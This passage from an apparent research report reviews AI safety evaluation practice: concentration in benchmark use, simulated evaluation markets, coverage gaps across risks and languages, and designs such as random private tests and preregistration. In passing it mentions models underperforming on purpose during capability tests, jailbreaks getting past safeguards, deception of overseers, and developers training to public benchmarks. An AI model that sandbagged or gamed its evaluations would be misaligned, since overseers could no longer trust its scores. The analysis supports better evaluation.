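In the second row, overuse cuts the popular test's pull from 9 to 9 × e⁻², or about 1.22, while the obscure test's pull stays at 1. The last two rows use Cebrian and colleagues' α of 1.5 and the largest β they tried. With those values, four repeated uses barely reduce the popular test's lead.

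The study's data come from two public lists, one of 418 AI models and one of 248 benchmarks, 134 of which met the requirement that their paper, code and data be openly available. Benchmarks spread from one subject category in 2016 to fourteen in 2024, but authority was concentrated in a few institutions. The study scored each benchmark's authority by its citations and its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and divided the credit among the institutions that created it. One institution held about 31% of the total and the top three held nearly half. By comparison, the most prolific developer had produced about 17% of the models.

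These findings fit both the prediction that evaluators spread out and the prediction that they crowd together, because people write tests on many subjects but a few tests get most of the attention. Shared tests do let people compare models directly. However, citations and stars measure attention, not which tests evaluators run on new models.

The exact degree of concentration is also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper gives the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one party holds everything, as 0.89 in one place and 0.675 in another. It also reports a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, of about 0.04, but a single institution with a 31% share would make that index at least 0.096.

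Cebrian and colleagues then ran simulations of 10,000 choices each and used the same index to measure how concentrated test use became. In the two-test example, a 90/10 split gives an index of 0.82 and a 55/45 split gives about 0.5. When almost no new tests appeared, one test dominated however heavily the model penalised overuse. Once γ, the rate at which new tests appear, reached about 1 in 10,000, the index fell below 0.2. Raising the overuse penalty made little difference. This suggests that rewarding new tests would do more to stop crowding than discouraging reuse of old ones.

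The published settings make this conclusion hard to accept without checking. If the chance of a new test is 1 in 10,000 at each step, a simulation of 10,000 steps would produce only about one, but an index below 0.2 requires at least six tests in use. The overuse penalty should also grow over time. Suppose a leading test has an authority of 1,000 and a newcomer has 10. With α at 1.5, the leader's pull is 1,000 times as strong. But if the leader's overuse is 200 higher and β is 0.05, the penalty divides its pull by about 22,000, and evaluators will strongly prefer the newcomer. Cebrian and colleagues have published their code, so others can check whether the simulation follows the printed equation.

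### A simulation of the wider market

Dave and colleagues simulate the wider market around evaluation. Their model has six developers, one evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of users, and it runs for 40 simulated months. The developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Users choose a model partly by its published scores, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities.

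In one version of the simulation, fixed rules determine what everyone does. In the other, language models make the decisions of developers, funders and the regulator. A result that appears in both versions is less likely to depend on the quirks of a language model or of one set of rules.

The main experiment tests whether private benchmarks make scores more trustworthy. It measures the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best match the test. In the runs with language models, when the evaluator switched from fully public to fully private benchmarks, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three. In the rule-based runs, it shrank on nine.

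The gap can widen because the private tests in the simulation weight a model's abilities differently than intended. For example, a medical test might be meant to depend 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning. A model that scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning gets 0.54. If the private version weights them 60% and 40%, the same model gets 0.58, although it is no more useful to doctors. In the simulation, the tests of clinical and legal reasoning inflated scores in this way because developers had put more effort into reasoning than knowledge.

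This consistent pattern disappeared when the private tests kept the public weights. So the experiment is mainly about private tests that measure something slightly different from what their providers say they measure, and Dave and colleagues didn't check whether this happens with any real benchmark. Hiding the questions may still help prevent cheating.

In a smaller experiment on evaluator capture, the evaluator is a business. Developers can pay to submit extra versions of a model and keep the best score, and those who pay also get early information about how new tests work. Testing many versions has a real precedent. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. In that research's simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

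The effect of capture on market concentration (how far a few developers dominate the market) differed between the two versions. The concentration index rose by an average of 0.041 over 30 rule-based runs, but a rise that large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20). In two runs with language models, it fell by 0.019 and 0.039. Two runs are far too few to settle the question, and the difference in direction may also be chance.

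In both language-model runs, capture widened the average gap between scores and satisfaction by about 0.01. In both, the developer that started with the strongest safety record also gained about 8 percentage points of market share while putting about 2 points less of its budget into safety. Dave and colleagues suggest that it benefited because it could use the extra submissions. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it doesn't predict how real markets will behave.

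### How the models treat the choice among risks

None of the three models includes an evaluator that chooses which known risks to test. In Bova et al., a company is either safe or unsafe, and an auditor has a single probability of detecting an unsafe one, so it can't test well for hacking and ignore self-harm. If it could, the vigilant scheme would encourage it to test the risks where the government was most likely to notice a mistake.

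Suppose an auditor would lose its payment of 1.2 if the government discovered a failure the auditor missed. The government has a 90% chance of discovering a missed hacking failure but only a 10% chance of discovering that a chatbot gave harmful advice to distressed users. If a model has both faults, skipping the hacking test costs the auditor 1.08 on average, and skipping the test for harmful advice costs it 0.12. Testing for each risk costs 0.5, so the auditor will test only for hacking.

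In the model by Cebrian and colleagues, tests differ in popularity but not in subject. Six equally popular hacking tests would therefore give a low concentration index of 0.17 while covering a single risk, and one dominant test suite that covered ten risks would give the maximum of 1. Every repeated use of a test also counts as overuse in the model, even when the evaluator is testing a new AI model. Coverage depends on such retests, so a penalty that spread evaluators across more tests could also leave new AI models without established tests.

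Dave and colleagues treat safety as one of six broad abilities, which hides the difference between, say, biological misuse and biased decisions. Their single evaluator scores every developer on every active test each month, so it never has to skip a retest to make time for something new. Published scores can only stay the same or rise, so a retest could never reveal the return of an old weakness. Dave and colleagues list competing evaluators and evaluators' reputations among the features they left out. A simulation would need both to explore whether rivals fill each other's gaps or leave the same ones.

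## Which risks are tested and which are left out

Measuring coverage requires listing a system's known risks and recording who has tested each one, how deeply, and on which version. The table does this for a hypothetical AI assistant that has just reached version 3.

| Known risk | Evaluations | Deepest test | Latest version tested | Tested by | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 12 | Two weeks of attempts by security experts | 3 | Developer and two third parties | Yes |
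| Biological misuse | 9 | One week of attempts by virologists | 3 | Developer | Yes |
| Deceiving its overseers | 5 | 200 multi-step scenarios | 3 | One third party | Yes |
| Biased hiring decisions | 3 | 40 multiple-choice questions | 3 | Academics | No, too shallow |
| Leaks of personal data | 1 | 5,000 attempts to extract data | 2 | Academics | No, out of date |
| Harmful advice to distressed users | 0 | None | None | Nobody | No |
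| Sexual images made without consent | 0 | None | None | Nobody | No |
| Fraud by impersonation | 0 | None | None | Nobody | No |

The assistant has had 30 evaluations, but they cover only three of the eight known risks, or 38%. Ten more evaluations of hacking would not change that figure, while one thorough test of each untested risk would double it to six of eight. If readers trust only third-party evaluators, coverage falls to two of eight, because only the developer tested for biological misuse.

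Rewriting the list of risks also changes the coverage figure. A developer that merged the three untouched risks into one, called "harm to individuals", would raise its coverage to three in six without running any new tests. The list is therefore more credible if someone other than the developer wrote it.

The AIR 2024 safety benchmark team listed risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, then compared three earlier benchmarks with the list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the broadest covered only 71% of the categories at one level of the list. The omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. The comparison shows what the benchmarks contain, but not whether anyone has run them on a current model.

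### What safety benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how aware researchers were of each risk and how well they understood it. Of these, 170 (81%) test risks that researchers have already verified, using prompts or scenarios chosen in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of a risk that researchers expect, for instance by automatically altering attack prompts. Five test a familiar machine-learning problem as a safety risk, such as the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

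The 81% figure is evidence against the idea that people who write tests ignore known risks in favour of unknown ones. It is compatible with the narrower claim that evaluators neglect retests, because a researcher can get credit for novelty by publishing a new benchmark for an old risk, and the review counts the benchmarks that exist, not how often anyone runs them on new models. The figure also doesn't show how the 170 benchmarks are divided among subjects, so many of them may measure the same few harms.

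The review found bigger problems with depth. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. A model that responds to 100 prompts with five mild insults would score 95%, the same as one that responds with five working recipes for poison. Only 36 benchmarks grade failures by severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled basis for the grades in just 14 of them.

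Most benchmarks (143, or 68%) also test single, isolated exchanges with a model. Such tests are better at catching a chatbot that answers a request for a dangerous recipe than one that encourages a user's delusions over several weeks. Only 72 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out, so people may take a good score on the others as a general sign of safety.

Besides published benchmarks, SecureBio, METR and the government institutes use private tasks and expert red teaming, which can test models in much more depth. The review is therefore probably a better guide to what academics make available than to how thoroughly evaluators test a leading model for hacking or biological misuse.

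### Languages, laws and settings

A risk can count as tested even when evaluators have checked it for only some of the system's users. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls the mismatch between the users a test is designed for and the system's actual users a "threat-model coverage gap". If the invented assistant serves people in six languages and evaluators tested it only in English, they have covered 3 of 48 combinations of risk and language.

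To see whether the gap matters, Gaikwad gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Software translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and other software judged whether each answer was unsafe. The model couldn't write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba, which made it look safe on the 25 copyright requests, so Gaikwad dropped them.

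On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. Most were in response to requests that included background context, where the unsafe share ranged from 12% in Tagalog to 24% in Swahili and Yoruba.

The samples are small (the 24% for Yoruba is six answers out of 25), and no speaker of the languages checked the answers. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between English and the other languages combined, but this overstates the certainty because the 375 requests are the same 75 in five translations. Machine translation could also have made some harmful requests harder for the model to recognise, but it strips out slang and local references that real attackers would use, so Gaikwad thinks the true problem is larger.

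Other work that Gaikwad cites also finds that models are less safe outside English. One automated method produced up to 195% more failures in long non-English conversations than in single English exchanges, although the conversations differed in length as well as language.

Researchers have argued that evaluations leave out some jurisdictions and settings, but they have not yet measured these gaps. Gaikwad contends that most benchmarks carry the legal and institutional assumptions of the American and British teams that write them, and that automated red teaming can't fix this. Software can search a list of harms faster than people can, but it won't detect harms missing from the list.

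Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are a precedent from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and the devices later missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

The lists of known risks have the same weakness. Incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so a harm that people report only in Yoruba may never enter the records that evaluators use to compile a list. The harm would then be missing from the invented table without lowering the coverage figure.

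### How much gets reported about social impacts

Developers say little about the wider effects of their models when they release them. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
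- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Annotators scored each source on each subject from 0 to 3. A source scored 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if its account was detailed enough to interpret. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and third-party sources averaged 2.64.

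Part of this difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party work by subject, such as bias, but included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned any of the seven subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the test was, and developers may have run tests they didn't publish.

The 2.64 also does not cover the evaluators that developers usually invite to test unreleased models. Reuel and colleagues left out reports from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because those organizations' tests cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. They also left out papers that were not peer-reviewed. So the third parties that study social impacts in detail are mostly a different group from those with privileged access.

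Developers and third parties both covered sensitive content more consistently than any other risk. At the other extreme, only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties rarely covered them either.

The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias declined less steadily. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. Across all developers, however, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

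Third parties mostly examined American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this reflects the models' popularity. This pattern resembles the crowding onto popular tests described in the previous section, and it means that third parties may not examine a little-known model used mainly in one region.

### The search for new risks

Lists of known risks go out of date unless someone looks for risks that aren't on them, and developers promise little of that work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the AI safety organisation SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks for managing severe risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Three sets of these criteria concern which risks are covered.

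| Developer | Classifying known risks | Searching for unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| NVIDIA | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 10% |
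| Naver | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 25% |

Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for monitoring after release. The lowest score was 0%, and Meta's 63% was an outlier. Meta describes regular exercises to think through new threats and says it may add new kinds of risk to its assessments. But it starts the process for adding them only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it may miss a model that can do most of the steps.

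Before release, no developer scored above 10%, and nine scored zero. OpenAI used to promise more in its framework. In an early version, it included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that the existing categories were almost certainly incomplete.

SaferAI's scores cover only written promises, so OpenAI received no credit for its contest to find novel vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its own framework that SaferAI had scored.

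The low scores, together with the two benchmarks out of 210, complicate the argument that rewards for novelty draw evaluators towards the unknown. Evaluators may get attention for striking results but not for the search for them. Looking for a risk that nobody has named can take months and yield nothing to publish, while a new demonstration of a familiar risk, such as deception, is more likely to yield a publishable result. If so, evaluators will do too few dull retests and too little open-ended searching. This explanation fits the figures, but neither SaferAI nor Yu and colleagues measured evaluators' motives.

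### Catastrophic and everyday harms

SaferAI's list of known risks for chatbots is hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, so a developer could score 100% for classifying known risks without mentioning biased decisions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for the risks they track, including that a harm be severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude familiar harms and slow harms that can be remedied.

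Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two co-authors argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this focus on catastrophe pushes common harms aside. They point to US laws and proposals, including an Illinois law that requires audits of catastrophic risk, and a federal bill and discussion draft under which licensed organisations would check the largest developers for the same kind of risk. Under a bill that Anthropic drafted, the government would act only on an imminent risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That proposal concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot whose bad advice contributed to 200 separate deaths.

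Kalkar and her co-authors fear that investment on these terms will produce evaluators who are good at answering developers' questions but bad at answering anyone else's. For example, an employer that uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know how the model treats them, which a test of its hacking ability won't show. They want new evaluation bodies to serve such organisations from the start, since adding the methods and expertise later would waste money.

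Some laws don't have the narrow focus that Kalkar and her co-authors criticise. Connecticut's pilot programme will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, and California's new system for designating verifiers isn't limited to catastrophic risks. Kalkar and her co-authors show what the laws cover, but they don't show that evaluators have moved away from common harms. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluator that could gain business from a wider remit.

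The case for putting catastrophic risks first is that some mistakes allow no second attempt. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes. SaferAI's researchers argue that AI developers can't rely on learning from accidents, since some harms could be global or irreversible and a model's capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Someone therefore has to test for these harms before they happen.

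Few outsiders have the skills and access to test an unreleased model for its ability to hack, but academics, journalists and regulators can study biased decisions or harmful advice after release, using complaints and public access. The detailed third-party work that Reuel and colleagues found suggests that this division of labour already exists to some extent. In a survey that Kalkar and her co-authors cite, respondents found independent verification useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was inadequate.

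This argument is weaker for everyday harms that are irreversible, such as suicide. Academics also tend to evaluate models after release, when people are already using them.

Testers should spend their time where it prevents the most harm, which may not be on the largest risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year and would kill a million people, so its expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A common harm kills 200 people every year. If a month of testing for the catastrophe would cut its chance by 1%, it would prevent 10 expected deaths. If a month of testing for the common harm would help the developer prevent a fifth of the deaths it causes, it would save 40 people. But if the month spent on the catastrophe would cut its chance by 10%, it would prevent 100 expected deaths and be the better choice.

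Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real models. But a twelfth evaluation of hacking will usually prevent less harm than the first, unless the model's hacking skills have changed so much that earlier tests reveal little. A first evaluation of advice to distressed users might prevent a good deal. The argument for prioritizing catastrophic risks therefore supports testing them deeply more than it supports leaving other risks untested.

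The two sides disagree less than it first appears, mostly over whether governments should build new evaluation bodies around catastrophe alone. Kalkar and her co-authors don't want independent checks on every AI tool. Their criteria for choosing which systems need checks include how severe and reversible the harm would be. They also consider how vulnerable the affected people are, whether the system uses sensitive data, and whether someone can contest its decision.

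### How far incentives explain the gaps

Incentives explain some gaps much better than others, and environmental reporting is the clearest case. Several developers once published detailed figures, so they had the data and a method, but reporting then declined. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Another said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

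Fear of embarrassment can also increase testing. Interviewees said companies test heavily for toxic output because it threatens their reputation, which fits the high scores for sensitive content. Bias gets less attention partly because companies think it threatens their reputation less, and one interviewee said that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay".

These interviews are about developers, who decide what to put in their own reports, so they provide little direct evidence about third-party evaluators. The study of system cards described earlier couldn't show whether funders influence what those evaluators test.

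A lack of measurement methods explains more of the gap in privacy and in the treatment of data workers. Reuel and colleagues think that even well-intentioned developers struggle to report on these subjects because there are no reliable ways to measure them. Bias is a mixed case, since a test that suits hiring may not suit medical advice. But the lack of methods isn't entirely separate from incentives, because someone has to pay to develop them.

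Some gaps remain because outsiders lack information. A third party can test a public chatbot for stereotypes, but it can't find out how many people labelled the training data, or what they earned, unless the developer discloses this. Developers may lack information too. One interviewee said some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it hard to estimate emissions.

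Limited resources are a poor reason to skip basic checks in other languages, since Gaikwad's experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer. Good tests need far more resources. For example, UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages that Gaikwad cites, draws on queries from 155 experts. One non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked the researchers to evaluate social impacts.

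Evaluators may also share a view of which risks matter. Kalkar and her co-authors cite research that describes close social and professional ties between evaluators and developers' staff, and warns of an intellectual "monoculture". Evaluators who think alike could leave out everyday harms even without financial pressure, so changing who pays them might not change what they test.

Laws can force a company to test for a risk it would rather ignore, as the interviewee's remark about regulation suggests, but a narrow mandate may direct the available testers towards the risks it names and away from others. Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from disclosing bad results. Criminal law can also prevent some tests, because in many countries a tester who tried to make a model produce sexual images of children would be committing a crime.

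## Test designs that reward broad coverage

The design of a test can change what developers and evaluators work on, even if the same people keep paying for it. Private tests lead developers to prepare for more risks because they don't know what will be tested, and there is a detailed mathematical theory of such tests. Other proposals aim to influence evaluators by requiring retests or making gaps in their work easier to see. Most of these proposals have been tried little or not at all.

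### What a public test leaves out

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study an evaluator that knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society. A task is anything that gives a model a score, from one question to a whole benchmark. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then decides what to train its model for, and the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest published score, while society wants the highest average score over all tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

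If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, work on anything else can't raise the developer's score and takes effort away from work that could. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed set that omits some tasks, there are circumstances in which the model that is best for the developer is worse for society than another it could have built. Hiding the exact questions doesn't solve this, because a developer that knows the subject of the test can still train for that subject alone.

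Suppose a developer has 100 days to spend on four known risks: hacking, biological misuse, biased decisions and harmful advice. Its safety score for each risk is the square root of the share of days it spends on that risk, so 100 days give a score of 1 and 25 days give 0.5. If the public test covers only hacking, the developer spends all 100 days on it and gets a published score of 1, but its average score across the four risks is 0.25.

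Now suppose the evaluator draws one risk at random from a private list, and the developer thinks all four are equally likely. Working only on hacking would give it an average score of 0.25, while spending 25 days on each risk would give it 0.5. The developer therefore spreads its effort, which doubles its average score across the four risks. This works even if the evaluator has tests for only two of them, as long as the developer can't rule out the others.

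A developer that can better predict which risks will be tested will spread its effort less. If it thinks there is a 70% chance of a hacking test and a 10% chance of a test for each of the other three risks, it does best to spend about 94 days on hacking and 2 on each of the others. The average across the four risks is then about 0.35.

Truong and colleagues prove a general limit on the shortfall, which is the gap between the best average the developer could have achieved and the one it does achieve:

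*shortfall ≤ 4B × D*

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, which is 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. *D* is the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and society's priorities, from 0 if they match to 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the 70% example, *D* is 0.45, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.8 on the shortfall. The actual shortfall is about 0.15, and no shortfall could exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees good coverage when the developer's beliefs nearly match society's priorities, but very little when they differ moderately.

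A random test can't encourage developers to work on risks they have never heard of. It works better for known risks, which developers can read about in published work.

### How repeated tests leak information

A score based on one random task is mostly luck, so an evaluator would normally draw several. If it draws *k* tasks, the variance of the score is about σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the private set. But the developer learns which tasks the evaluator used, and each one is a clue to what it will use next. After *t* rounds the developer has seen *kt* tasks, and the limit on the shortfall becomes:

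*shortfall ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + |F|)*

*|F|* is the number of tasks that matter to society, including any that the evaluator doesn't know about, so it can be much larger than the private set. With 1,000 such tasks, scores from 0 to 1 and 10 tasks drawn each round, the limit after ten rounds is 4 × 100 / 1,100, or about 0.36. The limit reaches 1 after about 333 draws and is uninformative from then on, because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

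The table shows the trade-off for the same 1,000 tasks. It assumes the tasks are pass-or-fail and the model passes half the time, so σ is 0.5.

| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in one round's score | Limit on the shortfall after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.05 | None (the formula gives 2) |

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because tightening one step in the proof would replace the 4 with a 2. It may be too optimistic in another, because the proof assumes that the developer's initial beliefs match society's priorities and that the developer gives those beliefs as much weight as *|F|* observed tasks. A developer that gave them the weight of only 100 tasks would learn much faster, and after ten rounds of 10 tasks the formula would already allow a shortfall of 2.

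The evaluator can counter the leak by changing the private set as it discovers gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest that it could find these gaps through users' complaints, audits of the languages and skills the set covers, and checks of whether models' rankings change when it uses different tasks. The faster it corrects the set, the more tasks it can reveal. Correction may be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds a year.

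### A simulated test of the theory

*Strategic Evaluation* uses MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, in its experiment. Truong and colleagues used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on eight underlying skills, and built a pool of 400 tasks. Their simulated evaluator knew about four of the skills, so it had 90 tasks to draw on. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

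When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the hidden skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own came close to the best result for society. Developers that lacked either the knowledge or the practice tasks fell well short.

The researchers also ran the test for 200 rounds. Without corrections to the private set, the shortfall kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. But it stayed below 0.006, far below the theoretical limit, which is too loose to be informative by the end of the run even with one task per round. With corrections, the shortfall rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

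Their formula for the best number of tasks per round was a rough guide. With slow corrections, it gave about 10, but the simulation did best with 3. With faster corrections, it gave about 12, but the simulation did best with 34, though a wide range of numbers did almost equally well.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works as the theory predicts when a simulated developer follows the theory's rules. No real developer took part, and MMLU-Pro doesn't measure safety. Hidden tests can also be bad, as in the market simulation described earlier, where some private benchmarks inflated scores.

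Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests publishing the procedures but not the questions in current use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that independent bodies keep the hidden test sets and control access to them.

### Using random checks on evaluators

Truong and colleagues assume an evaluator that acts for society, has no clients to please or reputation to build, and can run tests at no cost. Their theory is therefore about disciplining developers, and applying it to evaluators' own incentives is an inference.

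A funder or regulator could extend the idea by picking a known risk at random after an evaluation and asking for proof that the evaluator had tested it. The invented evaluator from earlier in this report has 100 staff-days and ten known risks it could retest, and it skips eight of them when a retest earns 1 unit of reputation. If it lost *L* units for failing a check on one random risk, each retest would be worth an extra *L*/10 units. A penalty of more than 6 units would make it drop one of its two new studies and skip only three risks. A penalty of about 17 units would make it retest all ten.

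The overseer would only need to check whether a test took place, which is easier than finding a failure the evaluator missed. But the evaluator could run ten superficial tests, so the overseer would also have to judge how thorough they were, at its own expense. There is no published trial of this kind of check on AI evaluators.

### A required core of retests

A simpler rule would require evaluators to complete a set of retests before they start exploratory work. Like the minimum harm level that could improve bonuses for novel red-teaming findings, it would reward new work only after the evaluator had met a basic standard. The retests would take time that evaluators would otherwise spend on research, unless clients or a pooled fund (described in the next section) paid for the extra work.

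Cheap screening tests could reduce that cost. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with simple, inexpensive tests and moving to harder ones if the results are worrying or unclear. For example, to find out whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, an evaluator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which directs the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds, the evaluator could move on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive of the three.

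If the hypothetical evaluator could screen each known risk in 2 days, it could screen all ten and still have time for two 40-day studies. If three of the screens led to full 8-day retests, it would have time for only one study.

Screening with easy tests works best for capabilities. Passing an easy safeguard test shows little, because a model that refuses a plainly worded request for a dangerous recipe may still comply when jailbroken. Failing an easy capability test also shows little if the model might be underperforming on purpose.

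A fixed core would also be easy to game. Developers could train their models to pass it, evaluators could rush through it, and whoever wrote the list could leave out awkward risks. Drawing each year's core at random from a longer list would make it harder to train for.

A regulator in the European Union (EU) that wanted to require particular tests would have to show that they were suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. Mougan and colleagues consider a test less informative if it can no longer detect changes in performance, so a regulator might struggle to justify repeating some old tests. The EU's code of practice already links heavier testing to the results of lighter tests, but it applies to developers and contains no instruction for outside evaluators to finish testing for known risks before looking for new ones.

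### Plans recorded in advance

Preregistration means recording a study's plan before seeing the results. Many countries require it for clinical trials, partly because drug companies used to withhold unfavourable findings. An evaluator that listed the risks it intended to test would find it harder to quietly drop a retest because the result was dull.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure for AI evaluations in which evaluators decide on their goals, design the tests, write a project plan and register it. They can change the plan later but must document and justify the changes. The procedure could also form part of an evaluation contract. Carro and colleagues note that developers say little in their recent reports about why they chose particular tests or whether they ran others that they left out.

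A good plan would also state the smallest failure rate the test could detect, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 such prompts without a failure. Stating the detectable rate would help readers tell these two tests apart, since both evaluators could claim to have tested the risk but only the larger test would give evidence that failures were rare.

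Evaluators would bear most of the burden of preregistration. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists recommended preregistration overall but associated it with more stress and longer projects. The extra work could be difficult for an evaluator that gets four days with a model. Plans for retests would be easier to reuse than plans for new studies, which might slightly favour retests. Evaluators could still explore freely if they labelled that work as exploratory, since the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) separates it from planned tests of a hypothesis.

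Preregistration does little to prevent narrow test plans. An evaluator that promises to test three of ten known risks, and does so, has followed the rules. It could also register several vague plans and publish only the one that turned out well, unless the registry eventually made all of them public.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". That study and the novelty-pay experiments had preregistered plans, so academics can clearly do it. It is less clear whether preregistration works for confidential tests before a release.

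### Stating what was not tested

An evaluator could also publish a list of the risks it didn't test. This is the first of ten recommendations that Yu and colleagues draw from their review of safety benchmarks.

| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Cover more risks | 1. State which risks the benchmark leaves out. |
| | 2. Search for failures beyond the prepared prompts. |
| | 3. Treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety concerns. |
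| Measure risk better | 4. Describe results as observed frequencies and relate them to real use. |
| | 5. Give a principled basis for severity scales. |
| | 6. Report uncertainty and add safety margins. |
| Connect scores to the real world | 7. Define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects. |
| | 8. Record the exact versions of models, prompts and graders. |
| | 9. Base tests on how people really use AI. |
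| | 10. Keep revising the benchmark with the communities it affects. |

The fourth recommendation can change which risks look urgent. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests for each of two kinds of harmful content. If one kind of request appears in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 1 of every 10,000, the model will produce the first harm ten times as often, even though its benchmark scores for the two are the same.

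The second recommendation includes a way to reward additions to a shared test. Benchmark maintainers would accept failures found by outside red teamers, check them, add them to new versions, and credit the finders. Red teamers would get some recognition for work that others can reuse, but people who retest those failures would still get no credit.

A statement of what an evaluation left out is easy to write, but it can embarrass the developer if it reveals that nobody tested for an obvious harm. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for changes, and evaluators have a reason to write something vague, such as "no evaluation can cover every risk". An outside body could make both harder by supplying a standard list of risks and asking for an entry against each one. Gaikwad proposes that benchmark authors state which languages, jurisdictions and settings their tests do and don't represent.

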